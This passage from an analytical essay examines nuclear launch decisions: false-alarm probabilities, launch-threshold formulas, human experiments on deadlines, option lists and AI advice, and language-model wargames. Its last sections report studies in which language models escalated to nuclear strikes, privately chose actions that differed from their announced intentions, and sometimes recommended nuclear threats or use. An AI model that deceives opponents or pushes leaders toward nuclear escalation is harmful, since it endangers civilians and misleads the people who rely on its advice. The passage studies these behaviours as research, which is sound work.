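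The longer an alarm goes unexplained, the more likely it is to be real, because checking removes false alarms but, if it works properly, does not remove real ones. In the crisis example, the chance of attack is 50% when the first sensor reports. If the alarm is still unexplained 10 minutes later, and only 13.5% of false alarms last that long, the chance has risen to 88%, even though no new evidence of missiles has arrived. This inference is sound only if the checks could have found the fault. If officers cannot detect that kind of error, the chance is still 50%. Faster checking would resolve most false alarms, but leaders would find the few that remained more convincing.

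### How sure a leader should be

A leader who has run out of time has to compare two possible mistakes, which Marsh describes as failing to respond to a real attack and responding to one that is not happening. With the same sensors, a stricter rule for launching makes mistaken launches rarer but failures to respond more common. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté‐Cornell and Neu, 1985) therefore compares four launch policies and makes the choice depend partly on how reliable the warning information is.

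Let C be the cost of launching on a false alarm, B the harm that a prompt launch would avoid if the attack were real, and p the chance that it is real. Launching is the better choice only when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which gives:

p > C / (C + B)

This is the earlier test for striking first, applied to missiles that already seem to be in the air. When C is 1,000, the threshold changes as follows.

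| Harm a prompt launch would avoid (B) | How sure the leader would have to be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 500 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 50% |

A country with submarines safely at sea is near the top of the table. B is larger if the leader fears losing the submarines or the command system as well as the silos, and such a leader can rationally launch on weaker evidence.

Suppose the threshold for launching is 91%, and two sensors report an attack during the crisis in the example. If their errors are independent, the chance of attack is 99% and the leader should launch. If half of the first sensor's errors also occur in the second, the chance is 66% and the leader should not. A leader who wrongly assumed the errors were independent would launch, and could start a nuclear war, despite following the rule correctly.

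The size of B is open to dispute. Launching early does not stop warheads already on their way, so it preserves only the use of weapons that might otherwise be lost. The deterrent value of launching early does not count towards B, because deterrence has already failed if the attack is real.

The formula also assumes that a leader must launch now or not at all. A leader with several minutes left should compare launching now with waiting for one more report. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models a similar choice for an intelligence analyst, who can warn a leader at once or wait until more is known. The analyst has to consider how long the leader needs to respond and whether successive signals are independent. Suppose a leader is 95% sure of an attack and the threshold for launching is 91%. If a radar report is due in two minutes and there are three minutes left, the leader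 should normally wait. Most of the value of extra decision time comes from cases like this, where a report on its way could still change the decision.

### Published estimates

Researchers began modeling accidental nuclear war after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) combined NORAD's alarm data with a model of the warning and launch sequence. They found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, and argued that both superpowers expected to be forced into it in a serious crisis. They estimated that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

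If a crisis brought five alarms and each had a 13.5% chance of remaining unresolved, the chance that at least one would remain unresolved is 52%, which makes the 50% figure less surprising. Barrett and colleagues interpret that figure as the chance of an alarm that would put a leader under great pressure to launch. It is not the chance of war, since the leader might still refuse. They also note that Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises happen.

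Marsh had already criticised an earlier version of the model, which Sennott and Crissey wrote in 1984. It counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, though NORAD resolved most of these by routine methods. It also assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if an alarm outlasted the deadline. Marsh argued that the number of conferences had risen so steeply partly because new sensors were more sensitive, the Soviets were testing more missiles and the military had changed its criteria for calling a conference.

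Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the yearly risk that a false alarm leads to a launch. They used a fault tree, an engineering diagram of how smaller failures can combine to cause a disaster. For each path through the tree, they multiplied the yearly rate of alarms by the chance of each further step, then added the results. For example, if there were two serious alarms a year, 2% of them reached a leader, and the leader launched in a third of those cases, the risk would be 2 × 0.02 × 0.33, or 1.3% a year.

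Because the true values are unknown, they ran the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. They assumed that both countries require two kinds of sensor in calm periods but only one in a crisis, which gives leaders more time and removes the main protection against error. Some of their inputs were:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a given year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% |
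| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days |
| Conferences on a possible threat, per country | 43 to 255 a year |
| Threat assessment conferences, per country | 0 or 2 a year |
| Average resolution time | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 |
| US decision time in a crisis, land-based missiles | 15 to 25.5 minutes |
| US decision time in a crisis, submarine missiles | 0 to 5.5 minutes |
| Russian decision time in a crisis, land-based missiles | 9 to 23 minutes |
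| Russian decision time in a crisis, submarine missiles | 0 to 1 minute |

When the race formula uses the values judged most likely, about 0.3% of false alarms of a land-based attack would be unresolved at the American deadline and 1% at the Russian one. For false alarms of a submarine attack, the figures are about 40% and nearly 100%.

Their average estimate of the risk of inadvertent nuclear war was 2% a year, with a median of 0.9%. In 90% of the runs, the risk lay between 0.02% and 7%. Calm periods accounted for about half of the average. When they assumed that no leader would launch in calm conditions, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

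They also calculated how more decision time would change the median. If both countries kept their submarines far enough from each other's coasts that a submarine missile took as long to arrive as a land-based one, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If only one country did this, it would fall to 0.5%. The number of alarms and the speed of checking stayed the same in these runs, so the whole reduction came from having longer to decide.

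The lack of a nuclear war since 1945 does little to test these numbers. Barrett and colleagues estimate that 37 years without one, from 1975 to 2012, would statistically rule out only best estimates above about 8% a year. At 2% a year, the chance of getting through those years without a nuclear war would be 47%. Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year for nuclear war of every kind between the two countries gives the result some support, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman.

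The inputs have serious weaknesses, many of which Barrett and colleagues point out. Their alarm data end in 1983, and NORAD has not published such figures since the mid-1980s. They assumed Russia's system behaves like the American one. They thought their crisis rate was probably too high, because it drew mostly on the Cold War. They also treated false alarms as unrelated to crises, although forces on alert may produce more of them. Safeguards can also weaken. According to Hayes, operators who warn troops overseas must take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, but a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis.

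The model also leaves out some routes to war. A later paper for RAND considers a conventional conflict near Russia's borders and a false signal from the Dead Hand system as possible causes of a mistaken Russian launch.

When Barrett and colleagues assumed fewer false alarms, their estimate of the risk did not fall in proportion, mainly because of their method. They had estimated the chance that a serious alarm would reach a leader from the number of past alarms that had been resolved before reaching one, so fewer harmless alarms meant less evidence that such alarms are usually stopped in time. Officers could face a similar problem if AI made false alarms rare. In the crisis example, cutting the first sensor's false alarms to a tenth would raise the chance that any one alarm was real from 50% to 91%, and the officers judging it would have had much less practice at rejecting false ones.

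The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch after being told of an attack. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues had a single case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Boris Yeltsin decided not to fire. From that case, they calculated an average launch probability of one in three. For a crisis they had no cases, so they treated every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which averages 50%. If the true figure were 5%, the crisis part of their estimate would be a tenth as large.

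## Experiments with people

Barrett and colleagues had one real case to estimate from when they asked how likely a leader is to launch after hearing of an attack. Experiments can supply more cases, although the participants are students, survey respondents and a few politicians. Experiments can also separate three possible causes of aggression that would occur together in a real crisis: a short deadline, advice from AI, and the list of options that aides give the leader.

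Writers often fail to separate the effects of AI advice from those of short deadlines. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI decision support may bias leaders toward aggression by speeding up decisions and creating "illusions of certainty". But confident software could sway a leader who had a week to decide, and a leader on a short deadline could act rashly without any software. To find out which cause matters, researchers have to vary one and hold the others constant. They have done this for the list of options and, on a small scale, for AI advice. The most direct evidence on deadlines comes from gambles over modest sums of money.

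### The Nuclear Biscuit

The Nuclear Biscuit, named after the president's code card, is the simulation people usually cite for the effect of a deadline. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a disarmament researcher, built it in virtual reality. The participant takes the oath as president, hears an alarm and follows a military officer to safety. According to D'Agostino (2022), in *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*, a clock then counts down from 15 minutes, with a warning that the United States will lose all its land-based missiles when time runs out. Aides offer three ways to strike back. The session ends when an aide shows the codes for ordering the launch.

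Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted the project, dates the data collection to the last four months of 2021. The participants were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. Accounts of the study usually say that 90% of 79 participants launched, but Riles puts the share at two-thirds in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner. Kütt gave no percentage when The Guardian asked, but said that "only very few decided not to respond" (reposted as ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*). That fits 90% better than two-thirds, though the study was still under way at the time. The two figures may cover different groups of participants. Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews in a data archive (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025), so other researchers should be able to count the launches.

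By either figure, most participants launched, but this does not show that the deadline caused them to. Testing that would require giving some participants an hour, or no deadline, and keeping everything else the same. *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (Weiner 2024) describes the research as "an experiment and two controlled observations" but does not say what the experiment varied. Until there is a result for a longer deadline, the simulation shows only how people behave under a short one.

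The interviews do suggest that pressure mattered. Weiner said that participants wished they knew more but felt they had to decide anyway. She also thought that some picked an option "just because they want to be over", in a remark quoted by Futurism. If so, they launched to escape an unpleasant situation. A longer deadline might let such people calm down, or it might prolong their discomfort.

It is also hard to say how many of the launches were errors. Participants heard that the warning might be false, and Riles reports that many escalated anyway. But whether a launch was unjustified depends on how likely the attack was and what a prompt launch could save, as in the earlier threshold formula. The scenario deliberately emphasizes what a launch could save, since its clock measures the time until the silos are lost. *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making* (Weiner 2020) presented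 the design as a way to study crises involving vulnerable land-based missiles, which critics blame for launch on warning. Global Zero, which campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, supported the project and helped design it. Participants might have launched less often in the same time if the simulation had also reminded them of the submarines safely at sea.

### The list of options

In the Nuclear Biscuit, all three options offered were strikes. Participants could refuse them, but had to think of doing so themselves. Weiner later tested how much this matters in a survey experiment, which she described to Scientific American for *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some respondents saw only nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when that option was listed.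 Most of the additional people who did so would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths.

In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente describe a large effect, in which "many" respondents choose restraint when they see the option not to launch and "most" retaliate when they don't. Neither account gives percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear. One objection is that survey respondents are used to ticking one of the boxes provided, so someone who would refuse to launch in real life may assume that the questionnaire doesn't allow it. But a president turning the pages of a briefing book during an attack might make the same assumption. Weiner concluded that aides should present the option not to launch with the same visual and spoken emphasis as the strikes.

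*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a much larger study by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, does give numbers. In the autumn of 2024, 2,957 American adults read a mock news article about a war that Iran had started. The United States was expected to win on the ground but lose American lives, and the number of expected deaths varied between versions of the survey. Respondents chose between continuing the ground war and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it sooner. About half were told the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and the rest were told it would kill 2 million.

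Later in the survey, everyone learned that the military had revised its plan and that both strikes were now possible. They then chose again, this time among the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger one.

| Respondents' choice | Saw the smaller strike first | Saw the larger strike first |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear strike, when only one was available | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| The smaller strike, when both were available | 28.2% | 34.9% |
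| The larger strike, when both were available | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Either strike, when both were available | 32.2% | 40.0% |

In the group that first saw the larger strike, support for using nuclear weapons rose from 27.6% to 40%. Part of that rise needs no psychological explanation. Someone may believe that ending the war justifies 100,000 deaths but not 2 million, and could only say so once the smaller strike was available.

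The bottom row is harder to explain that way. By then, both groups had the same three options and the same facts about them, and people had been randomly assigned which strike to see first. Yet support was almost eight percentage points higher among those who had seen the larger strike first. With more than a thousand people in each group, a gap of that size is very unlikely to be luck. Some people apparently saw 100,000 deaths as a relief after considering 2 million, and one respondent wrote that it was "kind of like a bargain".

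Support increased when people first judged the terrible option by itself and were then offered a milder one. An aide who opened a briefing with the largest attack plan and worked down could produce the same effect without meaning to. When people already had the smaller strike as an option, adding a worse one hardly changed their overall support. These published results mostly contradict Scientific American, which before the final paper appeared had described this as a decoy effect, like a shop displaying a poor deal to make another product look good.

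Other details of the scenario changed the answers even more. When the article mentioned no American deaths, 13.8% preferred the smaller strike to the ground war, compared with half when it gave 40,000 expected deaths. Even 100 expected deaths led more than 20% to prefer a strike. Slovic and colleagues also asked whether people agreed with eight statements meant to measure a taste for punishment, on subjects such as the death penalty and whether some people deserve to suffer. Those who agreed with at least five were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who agreed with one or none. If presidents differ as much, the choice of president may matter more than how aides arrange the page.

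Nobody in the study's scenario faced a deadline or an imminent nuclear missile strike, and the study did not compare hurried respondents with unhurried ones. It does show that a list of options can shift people toward nuclear use even without time pressure or a machine. In practice, a decision-support system might well write the list. It would then determine how many strikes a leader sees, in which order, and whether doing nothing is among the options. Its designers could test those choices on people in advance, because experiments like these are cheap to run.

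### Advice from software that seems reliable

*AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis by a student named Tao, reports a survey experiment that tested AI advice more directly and was modelled on Stanislav Petrov's false alarm. The psychologist Steven Sloman and Reid Pauly, co-author of the brinkmanship theory described earlier, supervised the thesis. The 113 participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

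Two of the three groups also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system trained on military data, but Tao had written the assessments. After each of the first four crises, participants found out whether North Korea had launched, so they could judge how good the AI was. It was right every time for one group but failed once for the other, giving an absurdly high risk in a crisis where little was going on.

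In the fifth crisis, which was the test, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. The table below shows the number of people in each group, calculated from the percentages and the total.

| Group | Struck first in the fifth crisis | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI that had always been right | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
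| AI that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

Automation bias is a fair description of what happened. The AI's assessment was supposedly based on the same 25 indicators that the participants could see, so it gave them no new evidence about North Korea. A careful participant might still have wondered whether the software had found a pattern that people miss, particularly after four correct answers. But participants could check the indicators themselves, and those who had seen the software fail once did so, or at least ignored its advice.

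The AI seems to have influenced decisions mainly by changing people's estimates of the danger. Across all five crises, participants tended to strike once they put the chance of a North Korean launch above about 61%. The AI's figure was 67%, so anyone who simply adopted it would be likely to strike. By the rule for striking first in the section on theory, a threshold of 61% makes sense if starting the war would do about two-fifths less harm than being hit first, which is at least arguable against a small arsenal. The mistake was believing the 67%. Software that gave an equally unfounded figure of 5% could presumably have led the same people to ignore a real attack.

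The size of the effect is very uncertain. The difference between the first two groups amounts to about eight people, and the data are compatible with a true increase of roughly 5 to 40 percentage points. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise. All three groups had the same 105 seconds, so the experiment cannot show whether a tighter deadline would have made participants rely on the AI more.

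Tao also had no group that received the same advice from a person. An expert human analyst with four correct forecasts might have persuaded just as many people, in which case the problem would be trust in a good track record rather than trust in AI specifically. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made that comparison in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), though for a simpler task. Some 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, with help from either a human analyst or an AI system. The adviser's stated competence affected their decisions. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This is mildly encouraging for trained officers, but less so for politicians who know only a little about AI.

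Tao gives reasons to expect that people would defer to software either more or less in a real crisis than in an online survey. People may follow a machine to save effort, and they would presumably make more effort with millions of lives at stake. Senior officials may also be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But stress and a heavy workload generally make automation bias worse. A real system might also weigh thousands of signals that nobody could check by hand, and officers might have worked with it for years without seeing it fail.

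### Training people to doubt the machine

One visible failure was enough to remove the effect in Tao's experiment. Petrov's distrust of the new satellites is consistent with this result. Commanders could easily build such failures into exercises.

However, the failure in training was almost identical to the one in the test, since in both the AI reported a high risk that the indicators did not support. A different kind of error, such as false data entering the indicators, might still have fooled everyone. The test also came only minutes after the lesson, whereas an officer might go years between a training course and a serious alarm. Every correct report from the system in that time would rebuild the officer's trust.

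Doubting the AI can also do harm, which the experiment did not measure. The AI was wrong in the test, so ignoring it was always the better choice. If Tao had added a sixth crisis in which the AI correctly detected danger that the indicators concealed, the group that had seen it fail might have done worse than the others. Harold Brown had the same worry after the false alarms of 1980. Training should therefore include cases where the software is right and the person's first impression is wrong. Without such cases, training may replace automation bias with a habit of dismissing the software.

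### When the opponent automates

Tao's participants used AI to judge an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz studied how people respond when the opponent gives the launch decision to a machine, the extreme form of tying one's hands. All their respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft. He then explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that an AI system would launch automatically. The table compares the automated threat with the one that left Putin in charge.

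| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the UK public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the UK public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 UK members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | Lower | No significant difference |

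Respondents to the first survey read an explicit statement that a computer would have the final say. The second survey omitted that statement, which made it a harder test of the idea. The politicians also read the milder wording.

The politicians' answers are the most puzzling. They put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon at about 39% for both kinds of threat, and saw little difference in the risk of an accident. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can reason with a computer, and so chose to be cautious. Another possibility is that giving in to an unprecedented machine is easier to explain to voters. Chance could also have played a part. The difference was 0.18 on the seven-point scale,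 and it was statistically significant only because Schwartz and Horowitz tested for an effect in one direction. Testing in both directions would roughly double the p-value of 0.04, putting it above the usual limit of 0.05.

These results are limited, but they count against the claim that AI makes people more aggressive. An opponent's automation made respondents somewhat more willing to back down, as the theory of brinkmanship predicts. The danger comes from governments that might want to exploit this willingness, and from the later effects of threats. Explicit nuclear threats of both kinds made the public more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons.

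### Teams and wargames

A president would probably have some advisers on the line, and people in groups can restrain one another or egg one another on. Wargames are better than surveys for studying this. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer report on games with 580 players in 115 teams. They ran the games at military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory, mostly in the United States but also in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Each team led a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival.

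The researchers varied what each team knew about cyber weaknesses. Some teams learned that hackers could disrupt their team's nuclear command system, some learned that their team could disrupt the enemy's, some learned both, and some learned neither. Each condition had between 27 and 30 teams.

The teams that feared losing the ability to fire mostly did not fire first. The greater danger came from teams that could hack the enemy's system. They were overconfident that the hacking would work, which made them more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. In one of the scenarios, between 11% and 21% of the teams with such a tool launched a nuclear attack, according to Schwartz and Horowitz's summary. Those percentages represent only a handful of teams in each condition, so the exact figures mean little.

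The overconfidence matters more for AI than the hacking does. If false certainty pushed teams toward attack while fear and doubt did not, then software that predicts how well leaders' plans will work could be more dangerous than software that leaves them unsure. The vulnerable teams were instead more inclined to authorize subordinates in advance to launch, or to automate the launch, which would remove people who might have stopped a mistake.

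Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues (2020) describe an earlier RAND wargame involving AI in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Human players led the two sides in a future crisis in East Asia, with widespread use of AI and autonomous weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues also thought that machines would be worse than people at recognising when an opponent was trying to de-escalate. This is one of the few experiments in which speed seems to have caused escalation. But it was a single game, with no comparison game using slower weapons, so it illustrates how machine speed could cause escalation without showing how often it would. The speed also came from the weapons, and the players did not face a deadline like the one in the Nuclear Biscuit.

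### What a shorter deadline does by itself

Many people expect haste to cause aggression because they think that the mistakes people make without reflection are mostly hawkish. The best-known case for this is *Why Hawks Win* (2007), in which Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon reviewed the biases that psychologists had documented over decades and argued that all of them favour advisers who recommend force. People exaggerate their own side's chances of winning, attribute an opponent's hostile acts to character and overlook the pressures the opponent is under, and undervalue a concession because the enemy offers it. In one experiment the paper cites, Israeli Jews liked an actual Israeli peace proposal less when they believed that Palestinians had written it.

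Another of these biases is a willingness to gamble to avoid a certain loss. Most people would rather take a 90% chance of losing $1,000 than lose $890 for certain, although the gamble costs $900 on average. Kahneman and Renshon thought that leaders who are losing a war may keep fighting for the same reason. In a nuclear crisis, a leader who raises the risk of war instead of backing down is gambling to avoid a certain loss.

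Kahneman and Renshon did not show that time to reflect weakens these biases. If it did, haste would make leaders more aggressive. But the advisers who still wanted an air strike a week into the Cuban missile crisis may have had the same biases as on the first day, with better arguments to support them.

Gambling experiments that varied only the deadline have produced conflicting results about losses. For *The Effect of Fast and Slow Decisions on Risk Taking* (2017), Michael Kirchler and colleagues tested more than 1,700 people in three countries. Some had to answer within seven seconds, while others had to wait at least seven or 20 seconds. The hurried group took more risks to avoid a loss and, less clearly, fewer risks to make a gain. In *Tempus Fugit* (2013), by Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann, participants normally gambled to avoid a loss, as Kahneman would expect, but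 became cautious under time pressure.

Neither result applies easily to a president. The gamblers played for small sums, had only seconds to decide, and knew the odds, whereas much of the work in a nuclear crisis is finding out the odds. If anything, the disagreement between the results suggests that time pressure has no single effect on people's appetite for risk, and that small differences in the task can reverse that effect.

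No one has made a similar comparison for the nuclear experiments described here, though it would not be difficult. Researchers could give one group two minutes and another half an hour to respond to the same warning, then divide each group by whether people received advice from AI, a human analyst or no one. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in launches from 9% to 18%, they would need about 225 people in each group they wanted to compare, over six times as many as Tao had. Some of the warnings should be real, so that researchers could also count the attacks people failed to recognise.

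Kirchler and colleagues also found that people who had to wait answered more consistently, with fewer random errors, than people who were hurried. This may matter more than the direction of the bias. In most decisions random errors would roughly cancel out, but false alarms of a nuclear attack are far more common than attacks, so nearly every error would be to mistake a false alarm for an attack.

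Suppose leaders face 1,000 alarms, of which one is real. Leaders with plenty of time misjudge real and false alarms alike 2% of the time, and hurried leaders 10% of the time. The unhurried leaders would launch on about 20 false alarms and the hurried ones on about 100, and the chance of missing the real attack would rise from 2% to 10%. Haste could therefore make mistaken launches much more common without making anyone more hawkish, and a delay could prevent many of them even if it didn't change a leader's temperament.

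## Experiments with language models

Researchers can put a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, through the same crisis hundreds of times, which they can't do with a president. They have asked models to lead imaginary countries and to advise real ones. The models almost never used nuclear weapons in some exercises and almost always did in others, and much of the difference came from differences in the rules. The best-known finding is that a deadline made a cautious model aggressive, but that deadline limited the number of turns in the game, not the time the model had to think.

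### The first wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play eight invented countries. Each simulated day for two weeks, the countries chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback.

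The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with details of the scenario. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the exact rates matter less now than the methods, which later researchers built on.

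### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

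Each turn had three stages. The model first assessed the situation and the opponent's honesty, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

The models chose from 30 actions. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

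| Score | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Returning all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven non-nuclear measures, from a formal protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear signals and threats, including a test explosion |
| 450 | A nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 to 725 | Wider nuclear attacks |
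| 850 to 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1,000 | A nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. In every game, at least one side made nuclear signals or threats. These seldom worked, since the opponent chose a milder action on the next turn only a quarter of the time.

No model ever chose a concession. The most accommodating action any model chose was returning forces to their original positions, which made up 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules also offered little reason to concede. A player could surrender but could not end the game with a bargain like the one over Cuba and Turkey in 1962.

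### What the 95% figure means

The most quoted figure from the tournament is 95%, or 20 of the 21 games. Payne uses it for two different results. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and "tactical nuclear use", meaning an action scored 450 or higher, also occurred in 95% of games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the first result in its headline and the second in a quotation from Payne.

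Both can be true because a game counted towards the second if just one player reached that level. Claude reached it in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The only game in which neither player reached it was GPT-5.2 against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond the mildest nuclear signal.

The second figure may still be slightly too high. It counts every action scored 450 or more, and two of those are threats to destroy cities, which a player could make without firing anything. Payne mentions three occasions when a player seems to have made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

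The models started an all-out nuclear war in three games, so neither figure means that they did so in 95% of them. AI Frontiers' commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) nevertheless reports that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". It also says that a newspaper headline was accurate in claiming that AI models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. The tournament had no human players, so it can't support that comparison.

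Two of the three all-out wars were accidents. Whenever a player chose an action at the nuclear level, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only the affected player knew this had happened. GPT-5.2 once chose a final warning and once chose several battlefield strikes, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on cities. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war.

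The accident rule resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. Accidents occurred in 18 of the games. The models could tell their opponent that a move was unintended, but none ever did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression, the same mistake that Pauly and McDermott expect human leaders to make.

### A last turn is not a shortage of time

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups.

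| | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |
| GPT-5.2's median peak score | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher | 17% of games | 100% of games |
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's average action | 78 | 200 |
| Claude's average action | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini's average action | 183 | 180 |

The 17% is one game in six, if the game against itself counts twice. The other two models hardly changed, so deadlines do not affect all language models this way. Claude was about as aggressive as before but won far fewer games, partly because it expected GPT-5.2 to remain restrained.

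Even for GPT-5.2, the games do not show how haste affects decisions. A model went through the same three stages each turn with or without a deadline. The deadline took away later turns in which it could recover. Suppose a losing player has a 20% chance of recovering by conventional means on each turn. With ten turns left, its chance of recovering at least once is 89%, but on the last turn it is only 20%. The player then has much more reason to gamble, even if it thinks as long and as carefully as before.

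The game also ends before the opponent can retaliate for a strike on the last turn, whereas a president who launches has to expect retaliation. A deadline in the game is therefore more like an expiring ultimatum than a missile in flight. In the simplified model of brinkmanship, such a deadline means that a player loses more by yielding, so a greater risk is worth accepting, but it does not make anyone's judgement worse.

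The deadlines also came with different stories. The open-ended games were about leading an alliance or about a rising power challenging a declining one. The four scenarios with deadlines were:

- In a race for minerals, whoever controlled more territory after 15 turns would win the whole concession.
- In a first-strike crisis, the players read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation.
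- In a fight for the regime's survival, the prompt mentioned the nuclear taboo but said that "all options must be considered".
- In a military standoff, one player was told that its conventional forces were weaker and that it had to rely on nuclear deterrence.

Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, but argues that the deadline is the more likely cause because each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios. The timing of the worst outcomes casts some doubt on this. In the first-strike crisis, Gemini chose all-out war on turn 4 of a possible 15, and one of GPT-5.2's accidental wars came on turn 5. Half of the games with deadlines ended more than two turns before the deadline.

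The race for minerals provides better evidence of a last-turn effect. On turn 15, GPT-5.2 was behind and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It used a nuclear weapon and won. Payne mentions earlier games in which the first-strike crisis had no enforced deadline, and GPT-5.2 held back even when told that its survival depended on attacking. Those games are closer to a fair comparison, but Payne does not report how many there were.

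The first-strike crisis also comes closest to testing warning verification. Each player received the same intelligence about the other, that it was preparing to attack, which put them in a position much like that of Schelling's householder and burglar. In one game, Claude noted that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on a mistake could cause the war it feared. It began by returning its forces to their original positions, and eventually won. But the models could not request another sensor reading or wait for a radar to confirm the report.

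Researchers could test the effect of haste properly by running the same scenario with and without a final turn and, separately, by limiting how much a model may write before it answers. None of the experiments described here set such a limit.

### Asking one question at a time

Most uses of a language model are closer to a staff officer asking for a recommendation than to a tournament. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation with 151 scenarios written by experts. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences, then gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

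In 76 of the scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed state on how far to escalate. It could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended one of the two nuclear options, almost always the threat. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude never recommended it.

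The same model often gave different answers to the same question. A model's five answers to an escalation prompt all matched in only 43% of cases. In 24%, they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. For DeepSeek, this figure was 42%, and most of its nuclear recommendations came from those prompts. An officer who asked only once would not know whether the answer was typical. Part of this variation was deliberate, since the researchers used a setting that allows randomness and shuffled the options each time.

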